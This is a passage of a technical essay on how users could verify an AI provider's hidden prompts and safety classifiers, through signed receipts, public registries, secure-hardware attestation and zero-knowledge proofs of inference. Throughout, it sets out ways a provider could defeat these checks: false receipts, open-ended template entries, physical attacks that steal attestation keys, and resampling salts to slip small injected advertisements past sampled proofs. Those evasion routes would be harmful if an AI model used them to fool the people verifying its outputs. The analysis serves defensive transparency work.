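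Certificate logs limit junk by accepting only certificates that trace back to an approved authority. Google's *Transparent Logging* also distinguishes logs that anyone can read from logs that anyone can write to. Neither helps here, because the provider itself adds the junk. A better rule would cap the number of active entries and retire any that the provider hasn't used for 90 days. The provider could also publish how often it used each entry, and auditors could start with the most used. Dummy entries that hide policy changes from attackers would count towards the cap, so the provider would have to use them sparingly.

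The provider could also receive a critic's message, write a special policy for it, register that policy and apply it a second later. The receipt would be correct, and the policy would have been on the list in time. Certificate Transparency has a similar gap. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate can be in use for up to twice the log's permitted delay before anyone can inspect it, or 48 hours under Apple's limit.

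A waiting period would close most of this gap. For example, the user's software could reject any policy that witnesses first signed less than 24 hours before the request. Witnesses timestamp their signatures, so the provider couldn't backdate an entry. However, a provider that discovers a new attack needs to respond within minutes. It could mark urgent entries as emergencies and open them to an auditor within a week. Frequent emergencies would be a warning sign.

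A single entry can also be broad enough to cover almost anything. For example, a provider could hash and register the policy "Add whatever text the situation requires". A more plausible example is a template such as "Do not discuss [topic]", where the software fills in the topic for each conversation. Requiring providers to register the exact words would prevent such open-ended entries, but it would also forbid harmless templates that insert the date or the user's language. A fair compromise is to register the template with a complete list of permitted values, and to commit to the finished text in the receipt.

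The same problem arises with software. Apple's log fixes the programs on its servers, but some settings can still change while a server is running. Apple lists these settings openly in its security guide, as a copy of the guide's contents page at ConductAtlas shows. A provider that registered only the name of its copyright classifier could lower the classifier's threshold for one customer without adding an entry.

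### When the receipt is false

Suppose that on 10 March the provider leaves out the copyright reminder, tells the model to recommend a partner's music service, and still sends the receipt shown in the table. All six checks succeed, because none of them examines the text given to the model. The nonce is fresh, the hashes match, and the reminder is on the public list.

In Certificate Transparency, logging one certificate and using another achieves nothing, because the browser holds the certificate that the website is using and can compare it with the log. With a hidden policy, however good the registry is, only the provider has both the registered text and the text in use, and the provider is the party under suspicion.

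The false receipt is still worth keeping because it records a specific statement the provider made about one conversation before it knew that anyone would complain. Without a receipt, a provider accused of advertising can say that it doesn't comment on safety measures, or that it no longer knows what happened. The user can compare the receipt with any contrary evidence that turns up later, for example if an employee leaks the real instruction or a court orders the provider to hand over its server logs.

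xAI's explanation in July 2025 shows that such evidence can even come from the company itself. If Grok's answers had carried receipts for the published prompt, xAI's account of the unpublished line would have proved those receipts false, and everyone who had saved one would have held a signed example.

Lying in receipts also takes more work than staying silent. The receipt contains a commitment to the model's full input, so for every altered conversation the provider would have to invent a matching input and keep it ready for auditors, alongside the real one. More employees would know about the scheme. If each false receipt had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure, a provider that issued 10,000 of them would have a 63% chance of being caught at least once. In practice the chances aren't independent, because all the false receipts could be protected by the same secrecy or exposed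 by the same leaked document.

A provider caught issuing a false receipt can still blame a software fault or a stolen key, so the receipt doesn't prove intent. How well receipts deter lying depends on the penalty. A talk by transparency.dev describes transparency as "reputation staking", and a receipt fits this description because the provider risks its reputation on each statement. That risk may be enough to deter a company whose customers can leave. It is a weaker deterrent when the hidden instruction is worth more to the provider than the lost trust, or when the real text is so well guarded that evidence against the receipt is unlikely ever to emerge. In those cases the user needs a signature from something that handled the model's input and that the provider can't force to sign a false statement.

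## Can secure hardware show which prompt and filters ran?

Many server processors can produce such a signature. They contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. The maker gives each processor a secret key that the owner shouldn't be able to extract. In a process called attestation, the processor uses this key to sign a statement of which software it loaded into the protected area. If the software that assembles the model's input runs there, the provider can no longer write whatever it likes on the receipt.

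### From loading the software to sending the prompt

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes attestation in a service that summarises private WhatsApp messages on Meta's servers, which use AMD processors. It takes four steps:

1. **Measure.** As the machine loads the software into the TEE, the processor hashes the memory that holds it. This hash is called the measurement, and it changes if anyone alters a single character of the program.
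2. **Sign.** The processor signs the measurement. It derives its signing key from a secret that AMD built into the chip and from the version of its firmware, and AMD certifies the key.
3. **Check.** The user's phone checks the certificate and the signature, then looks for the measurement in a public log, which the internet company Cloudflare hosts.
4. **Send.** If everything matches, the phone encrypts the message so that only this TEE can read it.

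A matching measurement shows which software is running, but someone still has to examine that software for bugs and deceptive behavior.

Encrypting the message to the TEE also stops the provider's other servers from changing it on the way. A provider that wants to keep reading conversations to monitor for abuse could skip this encryption and have the TEE sign a hash of the message it received, so the user's software would notice any change.

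### The reminder as code or as data

In the song case, the provider could build the 40-word reminder and the copyright classifier into the measured software, so that any change to either would change the measurement. But outsiders can judge a measurement only if they can inspect the software behind it, and publishing the software would reveal the reminder.

The provider can avoid this by publishing a small program that contains no secrets, and loading the secret parts into it as data. Call this program the wrapper. After the processor has measured it, the wrapper would do the following:

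1. It receives the reminder with its salt, the classifier with its threshold, and the model, all encrypted so that only the TEE can read them.
2. It hashes each one and rejects any that isn't in the policy registry.
3. It scores the user's message with the classifier and appends the reminder if the score reaches the threshold.
4. It runs the model and asks the processor to sign a record of what happened.

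The processor signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash

*d* = *H*(*n*, *x*, *K*, *b*, *C*, *M*, *y*)

where *n* is the nonce from the user's software, *x* the user's message, *K* a commitment to the classifier and its threshold, *b* whether the classifier fired, *C* the commitment to the reminder, *M* the hash of the model and *y* the reply. The user receives these values, recomputes *d* and checks the signature, without seeing the reminder or the classifier.

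This would prove that the provider added this text and that this classifier fired, the two claims from the start of the song case. It would also prevent the false receipt of 10 March. The wrapper computes *C* from the text it appends, so the provider could not use one text and get a signature for another.

The provider could still register an advertisement under the label "copyright", so an auditor still has to open the commitment.

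### What Apple, Google and Meta attest

Companies already use attestation for AI on a large scale, but mainly to assure users that nobody can read their messages. These systems reveal less about what happens to the prompt.

Apple lets outsiders inspect the most. The attestation must cover all code on its Private Cloud Compute servers, and Apple provides tools for running the published software on a Mac. If Apple built a hidden prompt into that software, researchers could find it. But ConductAtlas's copy of the security guide mentions "cloud-distributed assets" that the servers accept while running. If a prompt can arrive that way, inspecting the published software won't reveal it.

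Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for phone features, has a filter very like the one in the song case. Before an answer goes back to the phone, "AI Safety Modules" check it against Google's policies and look for copyrighted content. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that these modules run in TEEs. The researchers work for NCC Group, a security firm that Google hired to review the system.

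However, an internal Google system called Borg Prime checks the modules' attestation, not the user's phone. The phone trusts a key that Google releases only to approved servers. Anderson and colleagues concluded that this protects users well from rogue employees but not from Google "as a whole organization". In November 2025, Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) announced that the company was publishing hashes of its server programs and planned to let outside experts inspect attestations. With only the hashes, a user can't confirm that the copyright filter examined a particular answer.

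In Meta's design, the user's phone checks more, because the phone itself compares the measurement with the Cloudflare log, which covers model weights as well as programs. Some of the models classify their inputs, and Meta designed the system so that the company can't infer the results, even from the amount of traffic to those models. Meta therefore couldn't report how often such a classifier flagged an input. The TEE would have to send that information, either directly to the user or as a total.

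In May 2026 Meta used the same system for a private chatbot mode. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* says it sets a new bar for confidential AI but lists gaps, including unencrypted memory on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model.

No provider is publicly known to give users of a frontier model an attestation of the hidden prompt or filter behind a particular answer. Google comes closest, but Google, not the user, checks the attestation.

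Anthropic's 2025 paper on confidential inference distinguishes the model's owner, the user, and the service provider that supplies the computers (Anthropic). Confidential computing usually protects the owner and the user from the service provider. But to check for hidden interventions, the user needs evidence about the model's owner, who often also runs the service.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

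The research closest to the song case comes from Sahara AI and the University of Southern California. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) wanted to let developers prove that a named safety filter, or guardrail, had run before their AI agent replied. Developers don't have to reveal the agent or its system prompt.

The wrapper contains an open-source guardrail and handles all of the agent's input and output. The processor measures the wrapper before the developer loads the secret agent into it. For each reply, the user can get a signed document containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the message and the reply.

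Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They then tried to cheat by changing a line of the guardrail (10 times), a byte of the signed document (100 times) and the reply (100 times), and the checks caught every attempt.

Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. The signed document took another tenth of a second to produce and 5 milliseconds to check. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the agent, mostly because the whole guardrail program has to fit in protected memory. That is a large increase for a hobbyist but would be minor for a provider already paying for GPUs.

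The guardrail in this design is public and the agent is secret, whereas the song case needs a public wrapper with a secret reminder and classifier. The same arrangement works as long as the secret parts can't take over the wrapper. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text that the machine can't execute as a program, a condition the reminder easily meets.

A classifier is riskier, because some file formats for models can run code as they load. The security firm Trail of Bits found one such format, pickle, throughout Meta's language-model servers (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025). A wrapper should accept only formats that contain nothing but numbers.

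A guardrail that provably ran can still be inaccurate. In the tests, Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was harmless. Users can look up such figures because the guardrail is public, but a dishonest developer can also test its agent against the guardrail until misleading answers get through.

### Testing a secret classifier

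If the classifier is secret, users need another way to learn how good it is. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for cases where the provider won't share its model and the auditor won't share the test questions.

Both parties check the TEE's attestation, then load their encrypted material into it. The TEE runs the test and publishes a single result, signed together with the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. When a user sends a prompt, the TEE checks that it has loaded the tested model, then returns a signed document that links the model, the test result, the prompt and the reply.

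An auditor could test a provider's copyright classifier this way by loading 1,000 song lyrics and 1,000 poems that users wrote themselves into the TEE, which would publish how many of each the classifier flagged. The provider couldn't tune the classifier to the test because it never sees the texts. Each receipt could include the error rate alongside the classifier's commitment. Anthropic could use this method to prove an error rate for its frontier-development classifier without releasing the classifier.

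A reminder is harder to test because the auditor has to decide what to look for. For example, a test for copied lyrics would not find an instruction to recommend a music service. When the text is short, it is better for an auditor to read it.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea with a small Llama model on CPUs, since the TEE they used couldn't include a GPU. Running the model this way cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 for a similar setup without the TEE and $0.12 on a GPU. So the TEE roughly doubled the cost, and using CPUs instead of a GPU raised it about 22-fold. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and it answered 51.4% of a standard set of questions correctly instead of 58.9%.

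These costs don't predict what a modern service would spend, because some GPUs now support confidential computing. Guo and colleagues cite a measured overhead of about 20% on NVIDIA's H100, so a service with 1,000 GPUs would need about 200 more. That would be expensive for a large provider, but the provider could reserve the confidential machines for customers who ask for proof. The H100 attests only its own firmware and settings, so evidence about prompts and filters has to come from the CPU that controls it.

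According to Guo and colleagues, the choice of hardware is a bigger obstacle than cost, because only certain NVIDIA chips support confidential computing and providers that use Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's AI chips would have to redesign their systems. Google has since added similar protections to its own chips, so a company of that size can do it. Users then have to trust Google as the chip maker.

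### The provider owns the machines

These systems protect users mainly from hackers and rogue employees. A provider that wants to lie about its interventions is harder to stop because it owns the servers, can physically open them at any time, and won't report its own tampering.

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks that need physical access to a server:

| Attack | What it broke | Cost of the equipment |
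|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with older DDR4 memory | About $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory; the stolen keys also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs | Under $1,000 |

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are the main trusted execution environments (TEEs) in Intel and AMD servers. Both companies have said that these products aren't designed to resist attacks requiring physical access. That position is reasonable for a customer who rents servers from a large cloud company with guarded buildings, but it doesn't help a user who suspects the company that owns the building, since that company has physical access to the servers.

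A stolen attestation key is worse than a stolen message because whoever has the key can sign any measurement, and every check on the user's phone will succeed. A provider with the key could run one program, sign the measurement of another, and send out receipts that look valid.

Meta at first accepted attestations from any genuine AMD processor, so an attacker could have compromised a chip anywhere and used it to impersonate Meta's service, as heise online's *Writing Help* explains. Meta has since limited which processors its app trusts and published the identities of approved servers in outside logs. These changes stop outsiders from impersonating the service, but they don't stop Meta from tampering with the approved servers.

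Apple does more to protect its hardware. It takes detailed images of the parts of each server, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check the servers again when they reach the data centre, with an outside observer present (Apple). The accountants Ernst & Young also report on the controls over this process (Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026)). But Apple designs the chips and certifies their keys, so in principle it could certify a key for a fake chip. Anderson and colleagues make the same point about Google. They conclude that users have to trust whoever makes the hardware, because running a large model on data that the hardware can't read is still far too slow.

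Splitting control between companies makes cheating harder. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run on Google's servers, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple controls the software and Google houses the machines. For parts that could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two independent chip vendors. A permanent public ledger lists the hardware. An AI provider that used a similar arrangement for its receipts would need help from the company housing the machines to tamper with a server.

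Relying on two vendors makes a secret reminder more likely to leak. Suppose the provider runs the same reminder on both vendors' TEEs, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each. If users demand matching attestations from both, the attacker has to break both TEEs to forge them, which has a 1% chance. But breaking either one reveals the reminder, and the chance of that is 19%. Schnabl and colleagues describe the same trade-off for audits.

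Apple also hides users' identities from its own traffic system, so nobody can steer a particular person to a compromised server. If a provider tampered with 1 server in 100, a customer it wanted to deceive would reach a tampered server only about 1% of the time. The provider would have to tamper with most of its servers to deceive one person reliably.

Anonymous requests would conflict with some of the safeguards that providers use now, though. For example, OpenAI couldn't run its extra checks on risky accounts if it didn't know which account each request came from.

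Even with these weaknesses, attestation makes lying much more difficult. A provider only has to change a line of code to forge an ordinary receipt, but to forge an attested one, it has to get engineers to break into its own hardware on enough servers to matter and keep quiet about it. I expect a provider would first try one of several easier ways to lie.

### Honest attestations that mislead

A provider can mislead users without breaking the hardware if the attested program is only a small part of the service. In the simplest case, a wrapper in a TEE passes the user's message to an ordinary server and returns the answer. The attestation is genuine, but the provider can still add any prompt on the ordinary server.

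In the guardrail experiments, both the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard 3 ran on outside servers. The attestation therefore proved that the wrapper had asked an outside service to run Llama Guard and had used the answer, but not that the service had run it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that users have to decide whether to trust the outside services, and they suggest that the wrapper at least verify that it has reached the genuine service.

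*VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a related setup, in which a TEE sits between the user and an existing service and attests to the messages that pass through. The service needs no changes. The attestation would help in a dispute over what the user received, but it would not cover a reminder added inside the service, because the reminder would never pass through the TEE.

To close this gap, every component that handles the prompt needs an attestation, and each must check the next one's attestation before passing anything on. Meta's system does this between the program that coordinates a request and the models it calls. The user's software should also reject any wrapper that can send prompts anywhere else. Reviewers can check whether a wrapper can do this by reading its published code.

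An attested program may read a file that the provider can edit after the measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a serious case, which the firm found when it reviewed Meta's system before launch. The servers loaded settings after the processor had measured the software, so an insider could have used one of them to load a malicious program, and the attestation would still have been valid. Meta now restricts the characters these settings can contain and rejects dangerous settings.

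Such a file could do harm in the song case without any malicious program, for example by lowering the classifier's threshold for one customer. Trail of Bits' rule is to measure every piece of data the TEE loads or treat it as hostile. For hidden interventions, this means thresholds, templates and rules for particular customers belong in the signed record. Harmless settings, such as the number of requests to run at once, can stay outside if the wrapper limits them to a fixed list of values.

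The model can also change after the measurement, for example if the provider adds a small set of fine-tuned weights. *AttestLLM* (2025) guards against this on phones and other devices by repeatedly checking a random selection of the model's layers while the model runs, watching the memory that holds it, and blocking the program if anything changes. A server could use similar checks to catch steering vectors that the provider hasn't registered.

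Trail of Bits also found that Meta's attestations contained no timestamp or nonce. An attacker who broke into a TEE once could have saved its attestation and reused it to impersonate the service indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a nonce from each connection.

A separate flaw was that the phone did not verify the server's report of which security updates it had installed, so a server with old, vulnerable firmware could pass as an updated one. The phone now checks that report against AMD's certificate. The reviewers found 28 problems in all, eight of them severe. By launch, Meta had fixed 16 completely and four partly, and the eight it left were minor. Meta designed this system with security in mind, so other companies' first attempts will probably have similar flaws.

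A measurement is just a hash, so it helps users only if someone can connect it to source code that people can read. The usual way to do this is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program, and so the same measurement. But many build tools insert dates or arrange files differently each time, which changes the hash and stops others from reproducing the measurement.

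Neither Apple nor Meta offers fully reproducible builds. Trail of Bits found that Meta's software images weren't reproducible, and in 2026 it reported progress but no complete fix. Apple publishes its finished programs but only part of the source code, and outsiders can't reproduce the builds.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested how Apple's servers check the credentials that a device sends with each request. The published source code contains a check of the signature on one of these credentials, but the servers accepted the credential even after the researchers had overwritten its signature with zeros. The check apparently isn't switched on. This didn't expose anyone's messages, and an attacker would still have needed another valid credential. But even though Apple's system is the most open of the three, people who had read the source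 code for this check would have been wrong about whether the servers enforced it.

For hidden interventions, the wrapper should be small, fully public and reproducible. This is realistic because it only has to load and hash files, run the classifier and assemble the prompt. The software that runs the model is much larger and may contain trade secrets, so the provider could give that source code to several independent firms, which would each compile it and publish the resulting measurement. If three firms report the same measurement as the servers, the provider would have to corrupt all three to hide a different program. The firms would also have to test the running service, since Apple's servers skipped a check that was in the source code.

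## Can a zero-knowledge proof show it without trusted hardware?

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Anyone can check it on an ordinary computer, so the user doesn't have to trust a chip maker or the people who guard the servers. The proof has public inputs, which the user also holds, and hidden inputs, which only the provider knows. An honest provider can produce a proof that passes the check if the statement is true, but the chance of producing one for a false statement is negligible.

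The proving time depends on what the provider wants to prove. In the song case, it could prove that the text it says it added is in the registry under "copyright", which should take a fraction of a second. Proving that its committed classifier scored the message above the threshold would take seconds. Proving that the large model generated this reply with that text in its input takes a powerful graphics processor several seconds to several minutes, even for models well below the frontier.

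### Proving that the text is registered

An ordinary receipt names the registry entry *C* openly, which helps attackers who probe the filter. A zero-knowledge proof can hide which entry applied. The provider puts a new commitment *D* in the receipt and proves that it knows a text *r*, two salts *s* and *u*, and a tree path *π* that satisfy three equations:

1. *C* = *H*(*r*, "copyright", *s*)
2. *Root*(*C*, *π*) = *R*
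3. *D* = *H*(*r*, *u*)

The first equation means that *C* is a commitment to this text under this label. The second means that the path leads from *C* to the registry's root *R*, and the third means that the receipt commits to the same text. The user sees only *R*, *D* and the word "copyright". The provider draws a new *u* for every reply, so repeated uses of the same reminder look unrelated.

The proof covers about 20 short hash calculations: roughly five to hash the reminder with its label and salt, five more for *D*, and 10 for the path through a registry of 1,024 entries. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) measured 2.8 microseconds for proving the equations behind one such calculation, so 20 would take about 56 microseconds. This estimate leaves out other work, including the masking that hides the secret inputs. But even if that work made the proof a thousand times slower, it would take less than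 a tenth of a second.

The provider can also prove membership in yesterday's list instead of today's. The user then knows that the policy was at least a day old without learning which policy it was.

Hiding the entry also stops honest users from comparing entries and auditors from counting how often the provider used each one. If the registry has only one entry labelled "copyright", the entry isn't hidden at all, because the label identifies it.

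The bigger limitation is that all three equations apply only to the records, so the provider could still give the model a different text, as with the false receipt.

### How a model becomes equations

To prove what the model read, the provider has to prove the model's own calculation. Researchers call this zkML, for zero-knowledge machine learning.

A language model mostly multiplies numbers by weights and adds the results. If the inputs are 2 and 4 and the weights are 3 and 5, the output must equal 3 × 2 + 5 × 4, or 26. A model performs billions of these multiplications for every token. For functions that sums and products can't express, the provider and the verifier agree on a table of inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

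Checking these equations one at a time would take as long as running the model and would expose the weights, so proof systems use random tests instead. Suppose the provider says that multiplying *A* by *B* gives *C*, where each is a square table of numbers with 1,000 rows. Repeating the multiplication takes a billion steps, but the checker can draw a random column *r* of 1,000 numbers and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes three million. If even one number in *C* is wrong, the two results match with a probability of at most 1 in *p*, where *p* is the prime number at which the arithmetic wraps around to zero.

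Modern systems apply more elaborate tests of this kind to a whole model. They test values the provider has committed to, so the checker never sees the weights. The random numbers come from a hash of those commitments, so the provider can't know them until it has fixed its values, and the two sides don't need to exchange messages.

Floating-point arithmetic, which AI chips normally use and which rounds each result, fits poorly into this scheme. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which it rounds to 1,010. AI servers change the order of additions depending on how many requests they are handling, so the same prompt can give slightly different numbers. If that difference changes one token, all the tokens after it can change too.

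Provers avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers and fixing every rounding step. The provider has to serve this converted model to users, or the proof will be about a model nobody used. The conversion reduces quality. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters (weights), picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. It came closer to the original on tests, correctly answering 81.8% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with the original's 83.2%. Using more precise numbers in one part of the calculation would recover about a third of the lost accuracy on the text, but Solberg estimates that this would add 30% to 68% to the proving time.

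Using whole numbers introduces another risk, because the arithmetic wraps around at *p*. Sable, Solberg's system, uses a *p* of about 2.1 billion, which a chip can handle quickly, but some sums in the model reach half of that. If a sum could exceed *p*, a provider could pass off a result that is wrong by exactly *p*. Solberg built such a forgery, which changed every token a small test model generated. Sable rejected it, but would have accepted it if one limit in its equations had been looser. Users therefore have to trust that somebody has checked the proof system carefully.

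The remaining problem is size. A proof for Qwen2.5-32B on a 16,384-token text covers about 600 billion intermediate values and 700 billion table lookups. These don't fit in the memory of a GPU or its host computer, so Sable works through the model layer by layer and recalculates values it can't store.

### Proving times since 2024

In 2024, *zkLLM* could prove an inference by a language model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a later test of zkLLM's published code on Llama-2-7B took 388.3 seconds to produce the proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) focused on much smaller models, the size of GPT-2.

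Anthropic released the software for its system, FlashProve, in November 2026. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response. The company was concerned about routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model and attackers who tamper with the output. Solberg published Sable the same month and compared it with the other three systems.

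| System | Model | Proving time | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per inference | 183 kB |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion | About 22 seconds on a CPU | Not compared |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds of GPU time per 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | 141 MB |

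Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Generating a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same converted model, so a zkLLM proof would take very roughly 1,600 to 3,200 times as long as running the model. The two systems ran on different hardware, so some of Sable's speed advantage may come from newer chips.

FlashProve's overhead is similar to Sable's. Its proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times the prefill time of a production-style deployment according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), and 70 to 95 times according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Prefill is the stage in which a model reads its input, and it is much faster per token than writing a reply.

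The proofs have become faster but larger. zkLLM produces short proofs using elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. FlashProve and Sable use hashes, which are safer in the long run but make the proofs 100 to 800 times larger. A provider could send an 18.8 MB proof to a customer who asks for it, but could hardly send one with every reply.

Sable also isn't zero-knowledge, because each proof leaks a little information about the model. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, so Sable suits open models, whose weights are already public. FlashProve does hide the weights, but each commitment can cover at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, a service that altered 300,000 replies a day would need a new commitment about every 55 days.

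FlashProve isn't ready to prove the song case. By default it checks a single token, the most likely continuation of the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. If an output filter cuts a reply short, the proof still accepts what remains as a shorter reply. Anthropic's measurements cover windows of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, which is enough for the lyrics and the reminder but not for a long system prompt as well. FlashProve reaches its reported speed by proving 24 windows together, which takes nearly four minutes, so the proof would arrive long after the reply.

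The provider would also have to make the reminder a hidden input and prove that it is the same text as in the registry statement. If the provider proved the registry statement about one text and the model's calculation about another, both proofs would be valid, but the user would still be deceived. Using the same commitment *D* in both proofs prevents this.

### FlashProve-Next

Song, an independent researcher, has proposed a design that comes closer to proving a hidden intervention. Despite the name, Anthropic did not write it. Song objects that earlier systems prove a whole-number copy of the model, which is not what providers run. FlashProve-Next leaves the ordinary floating-point model in service and proves samples of its work afterwards:

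1. **Commit.** The provider publishes one value, *model_id*, which fixes the weights, the hidden prompts, the rules for injecting text, and the rule for choosing each token. It also publishes a one-time proof that this commitment is properly formed.
2. **Record.** While the model answers, the software records the inputs and outputs of each block of calculation, such as one multiplication by a table of weights.
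3. **Select.** The provider commits to the whole record. A hash of that commitment, the request and the reply then determines which blocks to check. Blocks that cost more to compute have a greater chance of selection.
4. **Prove.** For each selected block, the provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed weights and recorded inputs give the recorded output, within a margin for rounding.

The provider calculates the rounding margin for each block from error limits that it also commits to. In tests on five models, all 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix multiplication fell within their margins. If rounding sometimes prevented an honest provider from producing a proof, the system would be less reliable, and each failure would reveal something about the hidden calculation.

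The proof covers all of how the prompt is assembled, with no sampling. In the song case, the reminder and the rule for adding it would be part of *model_id*, and the provider would prove that the text in its record follows that rule. The rule can still contain conditions that the user doesn't know about.

When the provider rewords a reminder, everyone can see that *model_id* has changed, but they can't tell whether the provider changed a prompt or the weights. For now, the provider also has to repeat the one-time proof after a prompt change. That proof took about an hour for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is too slow for an emergency change.

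### What the samples catch

If a cheat spoils a fraction *s* of the work, each random sample misses it with probability 1 − *s*, so all *k* samples miss it with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*. Song's defaults are *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 105, which give 0.5¹⁰⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10³¹.

With twenty samples, the chance that they all miss the spoiled blocks would be one in a million, but the provider can retry. It can change one salt in its commitment to get a different selection, and repeat this until no sample lands on a spoiled block. The design therefore draws 315 samples, 105 from each of three pools: the work of reading the input, the work of generating the reply, and the choice of tokens. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service. The chance that any of them succeeds is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about 1 in 2 trillion.

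Smaller cheats need many more samples. The table applies Song's formula to one pool:

| Share of the work spoiled | Chance of escaping 105 samples | Samples needed for the same guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 4 × 10³¹ | 105 |
| 20% | 1 in 15 billion | 327 |
| 10% | 1 in 64,000 | 691 |
| 5% | 1 in 220 | 1,419 |
| 1% | 1 in 3 | 7,242 |

This is why Song tolerates deviations below a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would multiply the proving work by 6.6, and no practical sample can rule out a single bad block among millions. The 50% default is meant to catch providers that cheat to save money. A provider that secretly falls back to a cheaper model spoils nearly every block, so the samples would almost certainly expose it. Song doesn't guarantee that it will detect deviations in fewer than half the blocks, even if the provider makes them in every reply.

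Many hidden interventions are small in this sense. Suppose the provider inserts a 15-token sentence about a partner's music service into a 200-token reply, then runs the honest model over the altered text to create a record. At most 7.5% of the tokens break the token-selection rule. A check of 105 samples would miss them all about once in 3,600 attempts, and software could try that many salts in seconds. A steering vector added at one layer of a 36-layer model would also make only a few per cent of the computation incorrect. Song lists small changes to the output among what the design doesn't prevent.

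An outside source of randomness would make retrying harder. Song offers a mode that takes only 153 samples and makes their selection depend on an outside seed, but it is still designed to catch cheating that spoils half the work.

A provider could also mislead users while running the model honestly, by generating 20 replies to the same request and sending the one that happens to praise its partner. In FlashProve-Next, the provider contributes its own random number to each attempt, and Song excludes this trick from the guarantee as well. Sable handles it better by deriving all the random choices from a number that the user's software supplies, so only one reply is valid for each request.

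Song measured the proof on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. A proof with 153 samples took 450.2 seconds on one GPU and occupied 8 MiB. The system caught all 14 cheats Song tried. The headline results for larger models are partial. Song ran a development test with few samples on a 4-billion-parameter model. On a 30-billion-parameter model, one part of the check took 1.49 seconds, but the sampled weights were publicly visible.

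The proving work depends mainly on the weights the samples use, so proving a model ten times larger may not take ten times as long. However, Song has not yet finished the argument that the newer, faster version of the prover is zero-knowledge, and a provider with secret prompts would need that argument before using the new version.

The first version doesn't cover external classifiers, so the provider could prove that it added the reminder, but not that the copyright classifier fired. If the provider blocks a request completely, FlashProve-Next accepts an empty reply with a public code for "blocked by a classifier", without proof that any classifier ran. Song suggests committing to the classifier as a separate model with its own *model_id*.

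### What would proving a classifier cost?

For a classifier with weights *w* and threshold *t*, the provider would publish *K* = *H*(*w*, *t*, *v*), where *v* is a salt. For each flagged message *m*, it would prove that it knows *w*, *t* and *v* that match *K* and give *m* a classifier score *f*(*w*, *m*) of at least *t*. The user would learn that this classifier flagged the message, but not the exact score or the threshold.

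Nobody seems to have published how much GPU time this takes for a commercial safety classifier, but figures for other models allow an estimate. FlashProve proves 111 tokens per second for a model with 16.15 billion active parameters. Multiplying the two gives about 1.8 trillion parameter-tokens per second. At that rate, proving a classifier's run on a 1,000-token message would take about 0.6 seconds of GPU time for a 1-billion-parameter classifier and about 4.5 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter one. Both estimates assume that the provider proves many messages together, so each user would wait longer than these times.

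Using a very small classifier wouldn't reduce proving time proportionally. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer, and proving one part of a layer took 4.8 seconds at a width of 64 numbers and 6.3 seconds at 768. The time grew by less than a third for a twelvefold increase in width because most of the work goes into a lookup table whose size barely changes. For a 12-layer classifier of width 768, proving these parts alone would take more than a minute if the provider did them one after another. zkGPT's 22 seconds for a model of about that size is a better estimate for a provider without GPUs.

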